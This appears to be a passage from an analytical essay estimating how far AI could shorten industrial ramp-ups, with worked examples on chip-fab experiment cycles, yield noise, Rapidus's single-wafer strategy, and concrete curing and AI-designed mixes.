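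Simulators also create a diagnostic problem. Wünsch warned that most simulators of his day read the controller's signals too slowly to catch every change, so after a failed test an engineer could not tell whether the fault lay in the program or the model. Better computers have surely eased this, but a test can still fail because the model is wrong. Hoffmann, Schumann and colleagues (2010), in *Virtual commissioning of manufacturing systems a review and new approaches for simplification*, point out that the benefits of virtual commissioning depend on detailed models, and that the expertise and effort needed to build them deter smaller firms.

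A simulation contains only what somebody put into it. A simulated placer would have handled the yellow circuit boards correctly unless the modeller had built the real camera's difficulty with them into the model. To do that, the modeller would already have had to know about the fault. Simulation is therefore good at finding mistakes in a program's logic but bad at discovering facts about the factory that nobody has noticed.

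### What AI can take over

None of these experiments involved AI, so we have to estimate what it could save from how the work divides. The most promising use is generating control code, because a language model can run its program in a simulator, read the errors and try again overnight without risking a real machine.

An AI system could also be more thorough than a person. Schamp and colleagues cite research showing that the most common fault in this kind of software is a missing reaction to an undefined state, such as a sensor reporting a part where there should be none. The can press had 17 sensors. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ possible combinations. Most of these can never occur, but a programmer working by hand will not look at more than a few dozen. Schamp and colleagues worry that in manual virtual commissioning nobody can be sure the tester checked every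 requirement. They propose that engineers draw the allowed states and the moves between them, and that software watch for violations during a long simulated run. An AI system could draft those diagrams from the specification, although an engineer would still have to decide what the machine should do in unusual cases.

AI could also build the simulations. In the car factory, the model took nearly twice as long to build as to use, and Wünsch called for software that would generate models from design documents. The Slovak researchers list some recent steps toward this, including a tool that automatically generates simulations of electric vehicle charging stations. If a detailed model took a day of computing instead of ten weeks of an engineer's time, small firms could test every machine this way. This might matter more than any improvement in the programs themselves.

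Diagnosing physical faults is harder. A language-model agent with access to manuals, maintenance records and sensor logs can list possible causes in seconds, probably including some that a tired engineer would forget. But it also has to rank them, and both the failure-analysis review and the SciPredict tests give reason to doubt that language models do this reliably. In a fab, a convincing but wrong diagnosis can ruin a batch of wafers and cause weeks of delay.

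Fabs also use image recognition to sort defects into types. This speeds up the step from symptom to possible causes, since a scratch suggests handling and a ring of dead dice near the wafer's edge suggests a step that treats the edge differently from the centre. If engineers already know a pattern's cause, recognising the pattern may be enough to diagnose the fault. If the pattern is new, the classifier gives them a better description of the symptom, but they still have to find the cause.

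### Is unwritten know-how out of reach?

Experienced engineers know a great deal that they have never written down. Some people conclude that AI will never match them, because a model learns from records. Tyre and von Hippel give this view some support, arguing that an engineer's expertise lies partly in recognising clues in a particular place and partly in using the tools there.

The opposite view is that much of this know-how comes from experiments whose results nobody collected. Suppose a car plant has to match the paint on plastic bumpers to the paint on metal doors. For every new colour, engineers adjust the pigments, spray test parts, measure the difference and repeat until the two match. The results end up in e-mails, spreadsheets and people's memories. When the next car model arrives, a different team repeats much of the work, unless someone on it remembers the earlier trials. A file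 of every past trial might give a newcomer, or an AI model, most of that person's apparent instinct for paint.

Firms have a reason not to keep such a file, since the launch budget would pay for it but the benefit would go to a later project with a different manager. So the absence of records does not show that the knowledge could not be recorded.

The loose screws favour the second view, because what the users needed to know would fit on a label: "check that the camera screws are tight". But a better record of past trials would not have helped them, because they would never have thought to write down the state of the screws. As the engineer put it, "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data". To capture what he knew, the factory would have had to record things that seemed irrelevant at the time. Cameras and cheap storage make this much easier than it was in the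 1990s, though someone still has to point a camera at the right part of the machine.

Manual skill still has to come from practice, but for diagnosis the second view seems closer to the truth. Experts find faults mostly by remembering how things normally look and what went wrong before, and a plant could record both. AI cannot recover trials that firms failed to record over the past thirty years, so the first plants to use it will have sparse records. The gains should grow as later plants start with better ones.

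### How much shorter diagnosis could get

Let $n$ be the number of rounds a diagnosis takes, $h$ the time each round spends on thinking, including waiting for an expert to be free, $p$ the time each test takes, and $c$ the time to make and confirm the fix. Then the whole diagnosis takes

$$T = n(h + p) + c$$

AI can bring $h$ close to zero and reduce $n$ by choosing better tests. It has much less effect on $p$ and $c$. The result depends heavily on how long a test takes, as two cases with invented numbers show.

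| | Fault in a machine | Fault in a fab's yield |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, without and with AI | 4 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Thinking per round, without and with AI | 2 days and 0 | 5 days and 0 |
| Each test | 1 day | 40 days |
| Fix and confirmation | 2 days | 40 days |
| Total without AI | 14 days | 175 days |
| Total with AI | 4 days | 120 days |
| Time saved | 71% | 31% |

A reasonable range for the saving is therefore a third to three-quarters of the time from symptom to confirmed fix. Control software belongs at the top of the range or slightly above it. The can press experiment cut time on site by 75% with human programmers, and the brickworks review suggests a ceiling near 87%, if changes that need the site take no longer than the others. Yield faults that show up only on finished wafers belong at the bottom, and the saving could be smaller still if AI ranks causes poorly and the number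 of rounds hardly falls. The ramp-up as a whole gets shorter only when the plant was waiting for the diagnosis and nothing else.

When a fault comes and goes, confirming the repair is the hardest part to shorten. Suppose a machine stops at random about once a week. After a repair, a week without a stoppage is weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired machine would have a 37% chance of running that long without stopping. For $t$ days, the chance is $e^{-t/7}$, which falls below 5% only after 21 days. Engineers who understand the cause can sometimes avoid this wait by checking it directly, for instance by measuring the play in a new coupling. If they know only that the stoppages seem to have ended, they have to let the machine run for three weeks.

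## Experiments on the production line: how long each takes and how many are needed

Waiting three weeks to confirm a repair is quick by the standards of a chip factory, where one trial of a new setting can take months. Engineers seldom learn enough from a single trial, so they run a series, and each trial depends on what the last one taught them. The time they spend on the series is roughly

$$T_{\text{learn}} = R \times (t_{\text{plan}} + t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{measure}} + t_{\text{interpret}})$$

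where $R$ is the number of rounds that have to follow one another. As in a diagnosis, faster thought shrinks planning and interpreting and may reduce $R$.

The saving again depends on how long each run takes, and engineers in a fab can sometimes choose a shorter run. In the table below, 50 days is a recent figure for a wafer that gets priority at every machine, and the other numbers are invented.

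| Days per round | Wafers go through the whole plant | Wafers go through a few steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | 4 |
| Running | 50 | 5 |
| Measuring | 2 | 1 |
| Interpreting | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 14 |
| Total with instant thought | 52 | 6 |
| Time saved | 13% | 57% |

AI that thinks instantly would barely speed up trials that need the whole plant, but it would more than halve the time for short trials. How much physical iteration limits the ramp-up therefore depends largely on whether engineers can shorten the trials.

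### Why a wafer takes months

The best recent figures come from Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation in production. In the abstract of *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a talk on the company's plans at a physics workshop, Ishimaru (2024) put the time to make an advanced wafer at nearly six months. Koike (2025), the chief executive, gave 120 days for an ordinary batch in a conventional fab. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so both men had a reason to make other fabs look slow. But the order of magnitude is believable, since Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, had already put a trial at more than a month for priority batches on the simpler processes of 15 years ago.

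Much of that time is waiting. The machines are so expensive that owners want to keep them busy, and a busy machine has a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, batches arrive at random and take a random time to process. If a batch needs $s$ hours of work and the machine is busy for a share $u$ of the time, the batch spends an average of

$$\frac{s}{1-u}$$

hours there. A one-hour job takes two hours at a machine that is busy half the time, 10 hours at 90% and 20 hours at 95%. A real fab is more orderly than this, so its queues are shorter, but they grow in the same way as the fab fills up.

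Priority batches, which engineers call hot lots, go to the front of the queue at every step. Bohn and Lapré report that this roughly halves the time a trial takes, so an ordinary batch must spend at least about half its time waiting. Koike's slide appears to give 50 days for the most urgent batches in a conventional fab and 120 for ordinary ones, which would mean that ordinary batches spend at least 58% of their time waiting.

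Every batch that jumps the queue delays the others, so fabs limit how many get priority. In Bohn and Lapré's example, a development project gets five ordinary batches and two priority batches ("hot lots") a week, and its engineers decide which questions to use them on.

Some of this waiting comes from scheduling, which AI could improve by predicting which machine will run short of work and sending the right batch there. AI cannot remove the queues while the machines run near capacity. For that, the owner has to buy more machines or start fewer wafers. A new fab has short queues at first because it has few wafers, but it may have only one machine for a given step, and then every batch waits when that machine breaks down.

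### Stopping the wafer early

Engineers can also shorten a trial by starting it partway through the process. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a fault that makes chips run too slowly, which engineers have traced to layer 10 of 30. Each layer takes two days, so starting with an ordinary batch that has just finished layer 9 saves 18 days. The engineers treat 14 of its wafers the new way and 10 the old way. Layers 10 to 30 still take 42 days, and the engineers can't test the finished chips until then.

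If engineers can measure the result straight after layer 10, the trial takes a few days. They call this a short-loop experiment. To allow this, most chip designs include test structures, which are small extra circuits whose electrical properties show whether a particular layer was made correctly.

The short loop works only if engineers already understand how the fault arises, can measure it accurately in one layer, and are confident that the change will not upset a later step. Even then, Bohn and Lapré advise paying close attention to the first full production batches, in case the early measurement is a poor guide to the finished chip.

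A good early measurement can help more than any amount of faster analysis. Bohn and Lapré's best example comes from medicine. Trials of HIV treatments were very slow because HIV can take many years to cause AIDS. In the 1990s, a new test could measure the amount of virus in the blood. To learn whether this predicted who would fall ill, researchers tested stored blood samples that 1,600 patients had given ten years earlier and compared the results with who had died. Over 99% of patients with very little virus had survived six years, compared with 30% of those with the most. Later controlled trials showed that treatments that lowered the amount of virus also slowed the disease.

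A fab has the same kind of archive, with measurements of past wafers at every step and the final yield of each. AI could search it for early signs of a bad wafer that nobody has thought to look for. But a new fab's archive starts out empty, and an owner using records from an older site has to check that the same signs still indicate a bad wafer on different machines. Engineers face a similar problem when they forecast a chip's life from a short stress test.

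### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus proposes to shorten the total time wafers spend in the fab by using single-wafer machines at every step. Conventional fabs process wafers one at a time in some machines and in large groups in others, such as the furnaces that grow oxide layers. Koike claims that single-wafer processing throughout cuts the time for an ordinary batch from 120 days to 50 and for an urgent one to 15. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports the same figures.

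A wafer bound for a furnace has to wait until there are enough wafers to fill the furnace. At machines that process wafers one at a time, it also waits for the rest of its own batch. If a machine takes two minutes per wafer, each wafer in a batch of 25 is processed for two minutes and waits 48 minutes for the others. In a batch of 13, it would wait 24 minutes.

Single-wafer machines also make trials more informative. Every wafer in a furnace gets the same temperature for the same time, but a single-wafer machine can process each wafer at a different setting, so one batch can test 25 settings. According to Ishimaru's slides, the silicon will provide a hundred times as much data, and Rapidus plans to use AI models to search that data for the causes of low yield.

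Rapidus has not yet shown that any of this works at scale. Koike labelled his figures as in-house research data, and Ishimaru's chart of shorter production times came from a simulation Koike published in 2000. The chart seems to show that single-wafer machines cut production time by 40%, or by 60% if batches also shrink from 25 wafers to 13. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some single-wafer machines process fewer wafers than the batch machines they replace, which makes production more expensive and might lengthen it.

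Koike said that Rapidus had working transistors by 10 July 2025, 12 days after its first batch went in (Converge Digest, 2025). He promises 15 days even for an urgent batch, so this was probably a partial run that stopped once the transistors could be tested. He did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* noted that the company still had not published a yield.

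In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* relayed a Bloomberg story in which unnamed sources said Rapidus had missed a target to make working SRAM that summer. Chipmakers test a new process on large blocks of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, because any defect shows up as a failed memory cell. The sources also said Rapidus was fighting contamination in its clean room. In December, the company postponed some 2-nanometre production to the year ending March 2029 or later, blaming customers' more demanding specifications, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. It still expected to make some chips a year earlier.

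This is weak evidence against single-wafer processing, because Rapidus is also a new company trying to reproduce a process it learned from IBM. But it shows that short runs don't guarantee fast learning. If the reports are right, the fab still did not have working memory more than a year after it had working transistors, which was enough time for about two dozen successive 15-day runs.

TSMC's figures for its 2-nanometre process give a sense of the normal pace. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 50% of the SRAM test chips worked in April 2023, more than 80% in April 2024 and more than 90% in May 2025. If a run took 120 days, TSMC could complete only three in sequence in a year, or seven if it used priority batches ("hot lots") that took 50 days each. Its engineers must therefore have learned mostly from many parallel trials and from partial runs.

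The Arizona fab reportedly passed Taiwan's yields about six months after its first test wafers. Its N4 process is older and simpler, so wafers probably move through the line faster, but six months still allows only a handful of full-length rounds of experiments. Most of what the engineers needed to know must have come from Taiwan with the process.

### Noise hides small improvements

The length of each run matters more because a single run often doesn't give a clear answer. Wafers made under supposedly identical conditions still vary, which is called process noise. If a new setting raises the yield by 2% but wafers normally differ from one another by 20%, engineers can easily miss the improvement. They can also easily see an improvement where there is none.

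Bohn measured how much yield varies between wafers in the same batch. Five fabs gave him the yield of every wafer in ordinary production batches, some of them at several points in the product's life. Because a change to the process tends to multiply the yield, he used the logarithm of the yield and defined noise as its standard deviation within a batch. A noise of 0.2 means that wafers in the same batch typically differ from the average by about 20%. The average noise he found was between 0.09 and 0.39, while most improvements raise yield by 3% or less.

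Bohn then simulated the split-batch trials that engineers run, in which half of a batch gets the new treatment. A computer drew wafers at random from a real batch to make up two groups of 12, dropped those that the plant would have broken, and compared the average yields. Both groups had received the same treatment, so any gap between them was noise. Repeating this hundreds of times showed how large a gap chance alone could produce. He used this to calculate how often an engineer who adopted a new method only when it came out ahead would reject a real improvement.

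| Plant, and time since production began | Noise | Chance of missing a 1% gain | Chance of missing a 3% gain | Batches needed to find a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.5 years | 0.196 | 45.5% | 36% | 148 |
| A, 3.5 years | 0.094 | 37.5% | 18.5% | 41 |
| B, unknown | 0.391 | 47% | 40.5% | 630 |
| C, 1 year | 0.315 | 47% | 40% | 444 |
| C, 3 years | 0.196 | 43.5% | 28.5% | 184 |
| F, 1 year | 0.256 | 45.5% | 37% | 365 |
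| G, before qualification | 0.100 | 40.5% | 24.5% | 50 |

A single-batch trial of a 1% gain is nearly worthless in all of these plants because it does little better than a coin toss, which would miss half of all improvements. Plant A's later period is the only case in which engineers would miss a 3% gain less than 20% of the time. In plant B, they would miss even a 10% gain more than 20% of the time. The last column gives the number of batches needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% gain.

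Plant A at 1.5 years shows where such large numbers come from. With a noise of 0.196 and 12 wafers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$0.196 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.08$$

The engineers are looking for an effect of 0.01, which is one-eighth of that. Averaging over $B$ batches divides the error by $\sqrt{B}$. For a 90% chance that the estimate comes out above zero, the true effect has to be 1.28 standard errors, so

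$$B = \left(\frac{1.28 \times 0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 105$$

Bohn's own approximation is 148 batches, probably because it allows for broken wafers and because the noisiest batches do more harm than an average suggests. At 500 wafers, or 20 batches, a week, the experiment would take seven weeks of the product's entire output, or 14% of a year's production, to answer one question about a 1% gain.

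Since the noise is squared in the formula, halving it cuts the number of batches to a quarter. Doubling the effect does the same, so big improvements take few batches to confirm and small ones take very many. An engineer who also wanted no more than a 5% chance of adopting a useless change would need about 550 batches by the same formula.

These data are more than 30 years old, and four of the five plants belonged to one company. Modern machines hold their settings more closely, but chipmakers don't publish the yield data that would show how much the noise has fallen. Bohn probably understated the noise at plant A, because the engineer who supplied the data chose batches in which few wafers had broken. The square in the formula applies however noisy the plant is.

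### What better thinking can do about noise

Intelligence can reduce the noise that goes into the formula, though it can't change the formula itself. Plants A and G made the same product with the same process, yet G had about half as much noise as A even before it qualified. So plants can greatly reduce noise by running the same equipment differently. Bohn argued that engineers should put more effort into reducing noise early in a ramp-up, when it is highest and they have the most to learn. AI could help by comparing maintenance records, operators' adjustments and wafer results to find the sources of variation.

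Noise does not automatically fall over time. At Plant C, the number of batches needed dropped from 444 to 221 in six months, rose again to nearly 400 for a year, and then fell to 184. Yield improved slowly throughout. Bohn suspected that the engineers were working on the average yield rather than its variability.

One person in the industry told Bohn that plants processed up to a third of their special batches wrongly, because trial wafers need unusual handling at a few steps. An automated system that checked every instruction could save many of these trials without using any extra wafers.

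Short-loop experiments also reduce the number of batches needed. If each layer in a 30-layer process contributes equally to the variance, a measurement taken right after the layer being tested picks up only one-thirtieth of it. The 105 batches calculated for plant A then fall to about four. This assumes that the early measurement tracks the final yield perfectly, which it never quite does. Even so, the reduction is so large that it would often be worth taking weeks to find a better measurement before starting the trial.

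### Samples can run side by side, but rounds cannot

A trial of 148 batches need not take 148 times as long as a trial of one, because the batches can go through the plant together if the fab can spare the machines. TSMC planned to make more than 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona fab, which is more than 800 batches of 25, so 148 batches would be less than six days of output. After starting them, the engineers would still have to wait weeks or months for the wafers to come out.

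According to Bohn and Lapré, a new process usually runs only experiments at first and then moves to a quota, such as 5% of wafers. At 5%, a fab the size of TSMC's would have 40 batches a month for trials, and the 148 batches would use almost four months of the quota. A product running at 500 wafers a week would have a quota of one batch a week, and the same trial would take nearly three years.

Rounds are harder to speed up because engineers need one result before they can choose the next trial. They can get round this to some extent by preparing for every result. Suppose each trial has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next trial. Five rounds in sequence need five trials. To run all five rounds at once, the fab would have to run every trial that might turn out to be needed, which is

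$$1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$$

This takes about a fifth of the time but six times the wafers. A sixth round would bring the total to 63. Bohn and Lapré say that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at once, so a fab could save some time this way, but the total roughly doubles with each round.

Planning 31 trials in detail when at most five will matter is tedious for human engineers but easy for AI, so AI could make this approach far more common. The approach fails when a trial gives a result nobody planned for. This is common in a new plant, and the engineers then have to start a new round.

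### When to spend output on experiments

*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models the choice between running trials and making chips for sale as a problem of timing. In Terwiesch and Bohn's mathematical model, the plant decides each period how much capacity to give to experiments. Early experiments are expensive because they use capacity when the product sells for its highest price, but the plant has longer to use what it learns from them.

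A hypothetical example shows the two effects. A plant starts 1,000 wafers a month for 24 months. The price of a fully working wafer falls steadily from $10,000 in month 1 to $5,000 in month 19, then stays there. An experiment uses 300 wafers in one month, none of which can be sold, and raises the yield by two percentage points from the next month on.

| | Experiment in month 1 | Experiment in month 19 |
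|---|---|---|
| Yield at the time | 40% | 60% |
| Sales lost | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Later sales gained | $3.15 million | $0.5 million |

The early experiment costs a third more than the later one but brings in six times as much. Terwiesch and Bohn found that in some conditions the best plan is to use the whole plant for experiments at first, making nothing for sale, and then to stop experimenting and produce at full rate.

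If AI makes each trial more informative, the plant's owner has more reason to run trials early, and may sell fewer chips in the first months in order to sell many more afterwards. The ramp-up would still be shorter because output would rise more steeply, but the first chips would not go on sale sooner. Terwiesch and Bohn also consider the speed of production. Running the line faster causes more defects, so an owner who pushes for early volume can end up with a lower yield as well as fewer experiments.

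### Letting software choose the trials

Software can cut the number of trials by extracting more information from each wafer. Bohn recommended several statistical methods for this in 1995 and noticed that engineers used them rarely and inconsistently. He attributed this partly to ignorance and partly to noise so high that the standard methods were expensive or did not help enough.

In a factorial design, engineers test several changes on the same wafers. Suppose they have eight proposed changes for plant A, and each needs 148 batches. Testing them one at a time would take 1,184 batches. If each wafer gets its own combination of changes, with each change applied to half of the wafers, engineers can test all eight on the same 148 batches by comparing the wafers with and without each change. This works as long as the changes do not affect one another much, but in a fab they sometimes do. Mixing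 eight changes also requires special handling at eight steps, with a chance of error at each.

Finding the best combination of settings is a different problem, because engineers can use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. A machine with five settings and five sensible values for each has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. If the result changes smoothly with the settings, a simple curved surface with 21 coefficients may describe it well enough, and 21 well-chosen trials can determine those coefficients. An optimisation program fits such a surface to the results so far, estimates where the fit is least certain, and picks the next settings to try.

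Comparing 21 trials with 3,125 overstates the software's advantage, since no engineer would try all 3,125. An experienced engineer starts near settings that worked on a similar machine and changes the two or three that matter most. The software's advantage is greater near the end, when the remaining differences are small and the interactions between settings are hard to keep track of. At the start, it has no data to fit and little information beyond what people provide. A language model trained on the technical literature could supply some of that starting knowledge, though the SciPredict tests suggest that engineers should not rely on its confidence.

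The saving in calendar time is smaller than the saving in trials. If each wafer can have its own settings, all 21 trials fit in one batch and take one round. Someone working by hand might have needed three rounds, so the software saves two. If each wafer has to go through a furnace with 100 others that get the same treatment, the 21 trials need 21 furnace runs. This is why single-wafer machines and AI-chosen experiments suit each other, though Rapidus has yet to prove it.

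AI can also learn from wafers made in normal production. Settings drift slightly, and analysts look for a link between the drift and the yield. Bohn and Lapré call this a natural experiment. The samples are huge and the plant loses no output, but two things may vary together without one causing the other. If the yield is low whenever a certain night-shift technician is on duty, the cause may be the technician or the humidity at night. The method also gives no information about settings that the plant has never tried.

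Engineers can get round both problems by making small deliberate changes during normal production, each so slight that the wafers are still good enough to sell. Bohn and Lapré knew of little use of this method in factories, although people had proposed it decades earlier. Web companies use it constantly. Google ran experiments on about 1% of relevant searches, which could give a sample of a million in a day, enough to detect a difference of one part in 10,000. A fab can't get samples that large, and it waits months for each result. But the method loses almost no output, and AI could keep track of hundreds of small changes at once. In a chemical plant, engineers would also have to keep every change within safe limits.

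Some laboratories go further and run a closed loop, in which software picks each experiment and robots carry it out. Samples no longer wait hours or days for a person, which is a big gain when the experiment itself takes minutes. A closed loop would save less time in fabs, because they already move wafers by machine and their runs take weeks.

### Can simulation replace wafers?

A computer model of a production step gives an answer in hours and uses no wafers. Its results have no random noise unless someone adds it, so two simulated runs can show a 1% difference that plant A would have needed 148 batches to detect. If AI made such models easy to build and run, engineers could try thousands of settings and test only the best few in the fab.

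Bohn and Lapré describe a range of settings for experiments, from full production through pilot lines and laboratory tests to simulation with equations. Experiments closer to the simulation end are faster, cheaper and clearer, but their results are a less reliable guide to the real plant. They recommend the simplest setting that still captures the essentials of the problem. A steel company, for example, found that water flows much like molten steel, so it tested new equipment with water in scale models.

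It is hard to know what the essentials are, as the central researchers' untested theories showed at the tire cord plant. Bekaert, a steel wire maker, did most of its experiments on a special line inside its home factory because small laboratories left out too much of the complexity of full-scale production. Even then, people on three other lines, which were supposed to copy what was learned there, struggled to learn from experiments.

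In a fab, much of the lost yield comes from stray particles that land on the wafer, and Bohn notes that these come from the machines as well as the air. A model of an etching step can predict the shape of the hole, but not which pump has started to shed dust. Rapidus's reported contamination is a problem of this kind, so staff have to find its source in the plant itself.

Rare random failures are the hardest to simulate. When machines print the newest chips with extreme ultraviolet light, some of the smallest features come out malformed or missing by chance. TSMC's SRAM test chip holds 256 megabits, or about 270 million memory cells. If one cell in a billion fails, and failures are independent, about 76% of the chips have no failed cell. If one in 100 million fails, only 7% do. To predict the yield, a simulation would have to estimate the failure rate to well within a factor of ten. Actual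 yields are better than this because failures cluster and chips can carry spare cells, but engineers still need to make and test billions of cells to measure the rate. Rare failures also explain how Rapidus could have had good transistors but no working memory.

The argument for simulation is strongest for predicting the average result of a step with well-understood physics, such as how the depth of a hole changes with the power of the etching machine. Many questions in process development are of this kind. A new fab that copies a working process starts with most of those answers, and its remaining questions are largely about how its particular machines behave in its building. Simulation will therefore probably save more wafers before a ramp-up than during it.

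### A year of trials, with and without AI

Take a programme of six full-length rounds with the figures from the start of this section, which comes to 360 days.

| Change to the programme | Days |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| Instant planning and interpreting | 312 |
| The same, with four rounds instead of six | 208 |
| The same, with two of the four rounds as partial runs | 116 |
| Human engineers, six rounds, 15-day runs | 150 |

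Instant thought saves 48 days. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer rounds and from replacing full-length rounds with partial runs. AI can help with both, but engineers can use partial runs only when they have an early measurement they trust. In the last row, thinking takes as long as before, but the programme takes less than half as long because the wafers move at the speed Rapidus hopes for. With both AI and a fab that fast, the four rounds with two partial runs would take 46 days.

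## Curing, burn-in and life testing

Processing wafers quickly and choosing trials well do not shorten the wait for concrete to harden or for a weak part to fail. People who doubt that AI can speed up factories often mention these waits first, arguing that they are physically bound because thinking does not make a chemical reaction go faster.

Besides chemistry, the length of such a wait depends on the recipe and temperature somebody chose, and often on a contract or standard that sets when the next job may begin. People can change these choices and rules, and some have lasted only because nobody knew what would happen otherwise.

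### Why concrete takes 28 days

Concrete hardens because the cement in it reacts with water. The reaction is fastest in the first days and slows after about a month, but in some mixes it continues for years, according to the National Precast Concrete Association, an American trade body. Because hardening has no clear end, builders measure strength at a set age by crushing cylinders cast from the same batch. American specifications typically require 4,000 to 5,000 pounds per square inch (roughly 28 to 34 megapascals) at 28 days.

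The association calls 28 days an arbitrary age that standards writers picked so that everyone would test in the same way. It estimates that concrete reaches 75% of its 28-day strength in a week. Some mixes reach 5,000 psi in 24 hours, but faster mixes cost more. The association's members cast concrete in factories and want to deliver it early, so they have a reason to dislike the rule. But the American Concrete Institute, which writes the main American building code for concrete, also treats 28 days as a default. Under ACI's *Standards for 7-day and 28-day strength test results*, engineers judge strength at that age unless the construction documents name another.

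Engineers Ireland's *Assessing concrete strength and the use of temperature matched curing* argues for an extra test at 56 days or later when the mix contains a lot of ground slag, a by-product of steelmaking that hardens slowly. The later test could allow builders to use leaner mixes.

Engineers have complained for a century about the 28-day wait for concrete test results. Slater (1926), in *Relation of 7-Day to 28-Day Compressive Strength of Mortar and Concrete*, blamed the wait on a widespread belief that the 7-day result had little to do with the 28-day one, which kept builders from relying on the earlier test. Mather (1976), in *How Soon is Soon Enough?*, argued that the only time soon enough to know that a batch is right is before it leaves the mixer. He reasoned that if the builder mixes the intended materials in the intended proportions, the concrete will be right at every age, and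 a test at any age merely confirms it. By this argument, a builder who stops work until day 28 is mostly waiting to confirm what could have been known at the mixer.

### How strong it has to be for the next job

A builder can start the next job once the concrete is strong enough for it, even if it hasn't reached full strength. American road departments have tested how strong it needs to be more thoroughly than most builders have, because each day a road stays closed inconveniences thousands of drivers.

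Zeller, Masten and Hanson (2026) report in *Revisiting (Early Opening) Strengths for Pavement* that Minnesota used to keep traffic off a new concrete road for seven days or until the concrete reached about 3,000 psi. Since 2023 the threshold has been 2,000 psi, or 300 psi in a bending test, and the road still opens after seven days if that comes first. Masten, the state's concrete engineer, reports that contractors now reach the required strength in one day instead of two or three, and that this seemed to save a day or more on most projects that summer. On one motorway job near St Paul, planners who had left out a whole phase of the work recovered 15 working days by redoing the schedule with the 300 psi figure.

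The evidence for the change came partly from a test road that Minnesota built in 2017. Researchers drove a snowplow over sections of six-inch concrete when they were 3 to 10½ hours old, and left one section unloaded. From day six, an 80,000-pound lorry drove over the sections 80 times a day. The early passes left ruts, but cores drilled from the road showed no damage, and nobody saw further damage until about 2023. Masten estimates that the concrete's bending strength at the earliest loading was 73 psi, about a quarter of what the new rule requires.

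This is good evidence that the old rule for roads was too strict, but weaker evidence for buildings, because the ground supports a road along its whole length, whereas a floor between two columns has to carry its own weight and everything on it. The test covered one road with one thickness of concrete. Zeller also speaks for Minnesota's concrete paving contractors, who gain when roads open early.

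Rules elsewhere vary a lot. In Florida, FDOT's *Slab Replacement Maturity Guidelines* call for 2,200 psi before drivers return to a repaired lane and 3,000 psi at 24 hours. Texas lets contractors open a road early if they can show its strength, but TxDOT's *Maturity Method* still requires them to complete the specified curing. Curing keeps the concrete moist so that the reaction can continue, and it protects the finished surface even after the slab is strong enough to drive on.

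### Heat, and sensors that measure it

Warm concrete hardens faster. NRMCA's *Maturity Methods to Estimate Concrete Strength* (2021), from the American ready-mixed concrete association, gives the example of a mix that may be about as strong after three days at 27°C as after seven days at 10°C. In a cold climate, a contractor can cover the slab with insulating blankets to hold in the heat the hardening reaction gives off.

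The same relationship lets a thermometer stand in for a strength test. Engineers first crush or bend samples of the mix at several ages while recording their temperature. They then bury a sensor in the real slab and add up its temperature over time until the total matches the one at which the samples were strong enough. Hanson, of Iowa's transport department, gives the readings for a road that a crew poured at 10 in the morning in September 1999. Iowa's formula adds 10 to the temperature in degrees Celsius and multiplies by the hours. The slab averaged 29°C for the first five hours, so it earned

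$$(29 + 10) \times 5 = 195$$

degree-hours. By seven the next morning the total was 773, and by six that evening it was 1,108. The samples had shown that this mix needed 1,058 to reach the required 500 psi in bending, so the road was ready after 32 hours.

The test cylinders that builders leave beside a slab are a poorer guide to its strength, because small cylinders lose heat faster than a large slab and are often weaker as a result. But the sensor method infers strength from heat, so if the plant delivers a batch with too much water, the temperature record can look normal while the concrete is weak. NRMCA therefore recommends extra tests before any dangerous step, such as removing the forms that hold up a floor.

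Newer sensors avoid that problem by measuring the concrete itself. Caltrans' *Real-Time Monitoring of Concrete Strength to Determine Optimal Traffic Opening Time* reports on a project that installed more than 800 of them on over 100 jobs and found results comparable to crushed-cylinder tests. Cheap sensors like these could remove most of the waiting caused by not knowing how strong the slab already is.

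### Mixes designed by AI

The other way to shorten the wait is to change the recipe. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mix with 0.25 parts water to one part cement and other binders reached about 2,200 psi after one day and 6,000 psi after three, while a mix with 0.35 parts water reached about 710 and 3,200 psi. Masten warns that contractors who seek early strength can end up with concrete that does not last, and she would rather lower the required strength than speed up the mix.

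Baten and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Meta, trained a model on 533 strength measurements from 123 concrete mixes, each tested at ages from 1 to 28 days. The model forecasts how the strength of an untried mix will develop over time, with a margin of error, and an optimisation program uses these forecasts to pick the next mix to cast. On 12 mixes held back from training, the typical error was about 690 psi across all ages and 540 psi at one day. The model is very useful for choosing which mixes to try, but an error of 540 psi is much too large for deciding whether a day-old road can carry traffic at 2,000 psi, so a builder would still put a sensor in the slab. The model also leaves out durability and how easily crews can place the mix, and it may fail on materials from other suppliers.

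The best-known result is a concrete floor at Meta's data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. Meta worked with the supplier Amrize and the university. Within two rounds of tests, and with small adjustments by people, its program found mixes that beat standard low-carbon ones (Meta, 2025). ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center* reports that the search took 18 physical trials, about a tenth of the usual number. The project needed 1,500 psi in three days. According to Slag Cement Association's *Meta AI-Designed Mix for Rosemount Data Center*, the mix passed 2,000 psi in 24 hours and came close to 7,000 psi at 28 days.

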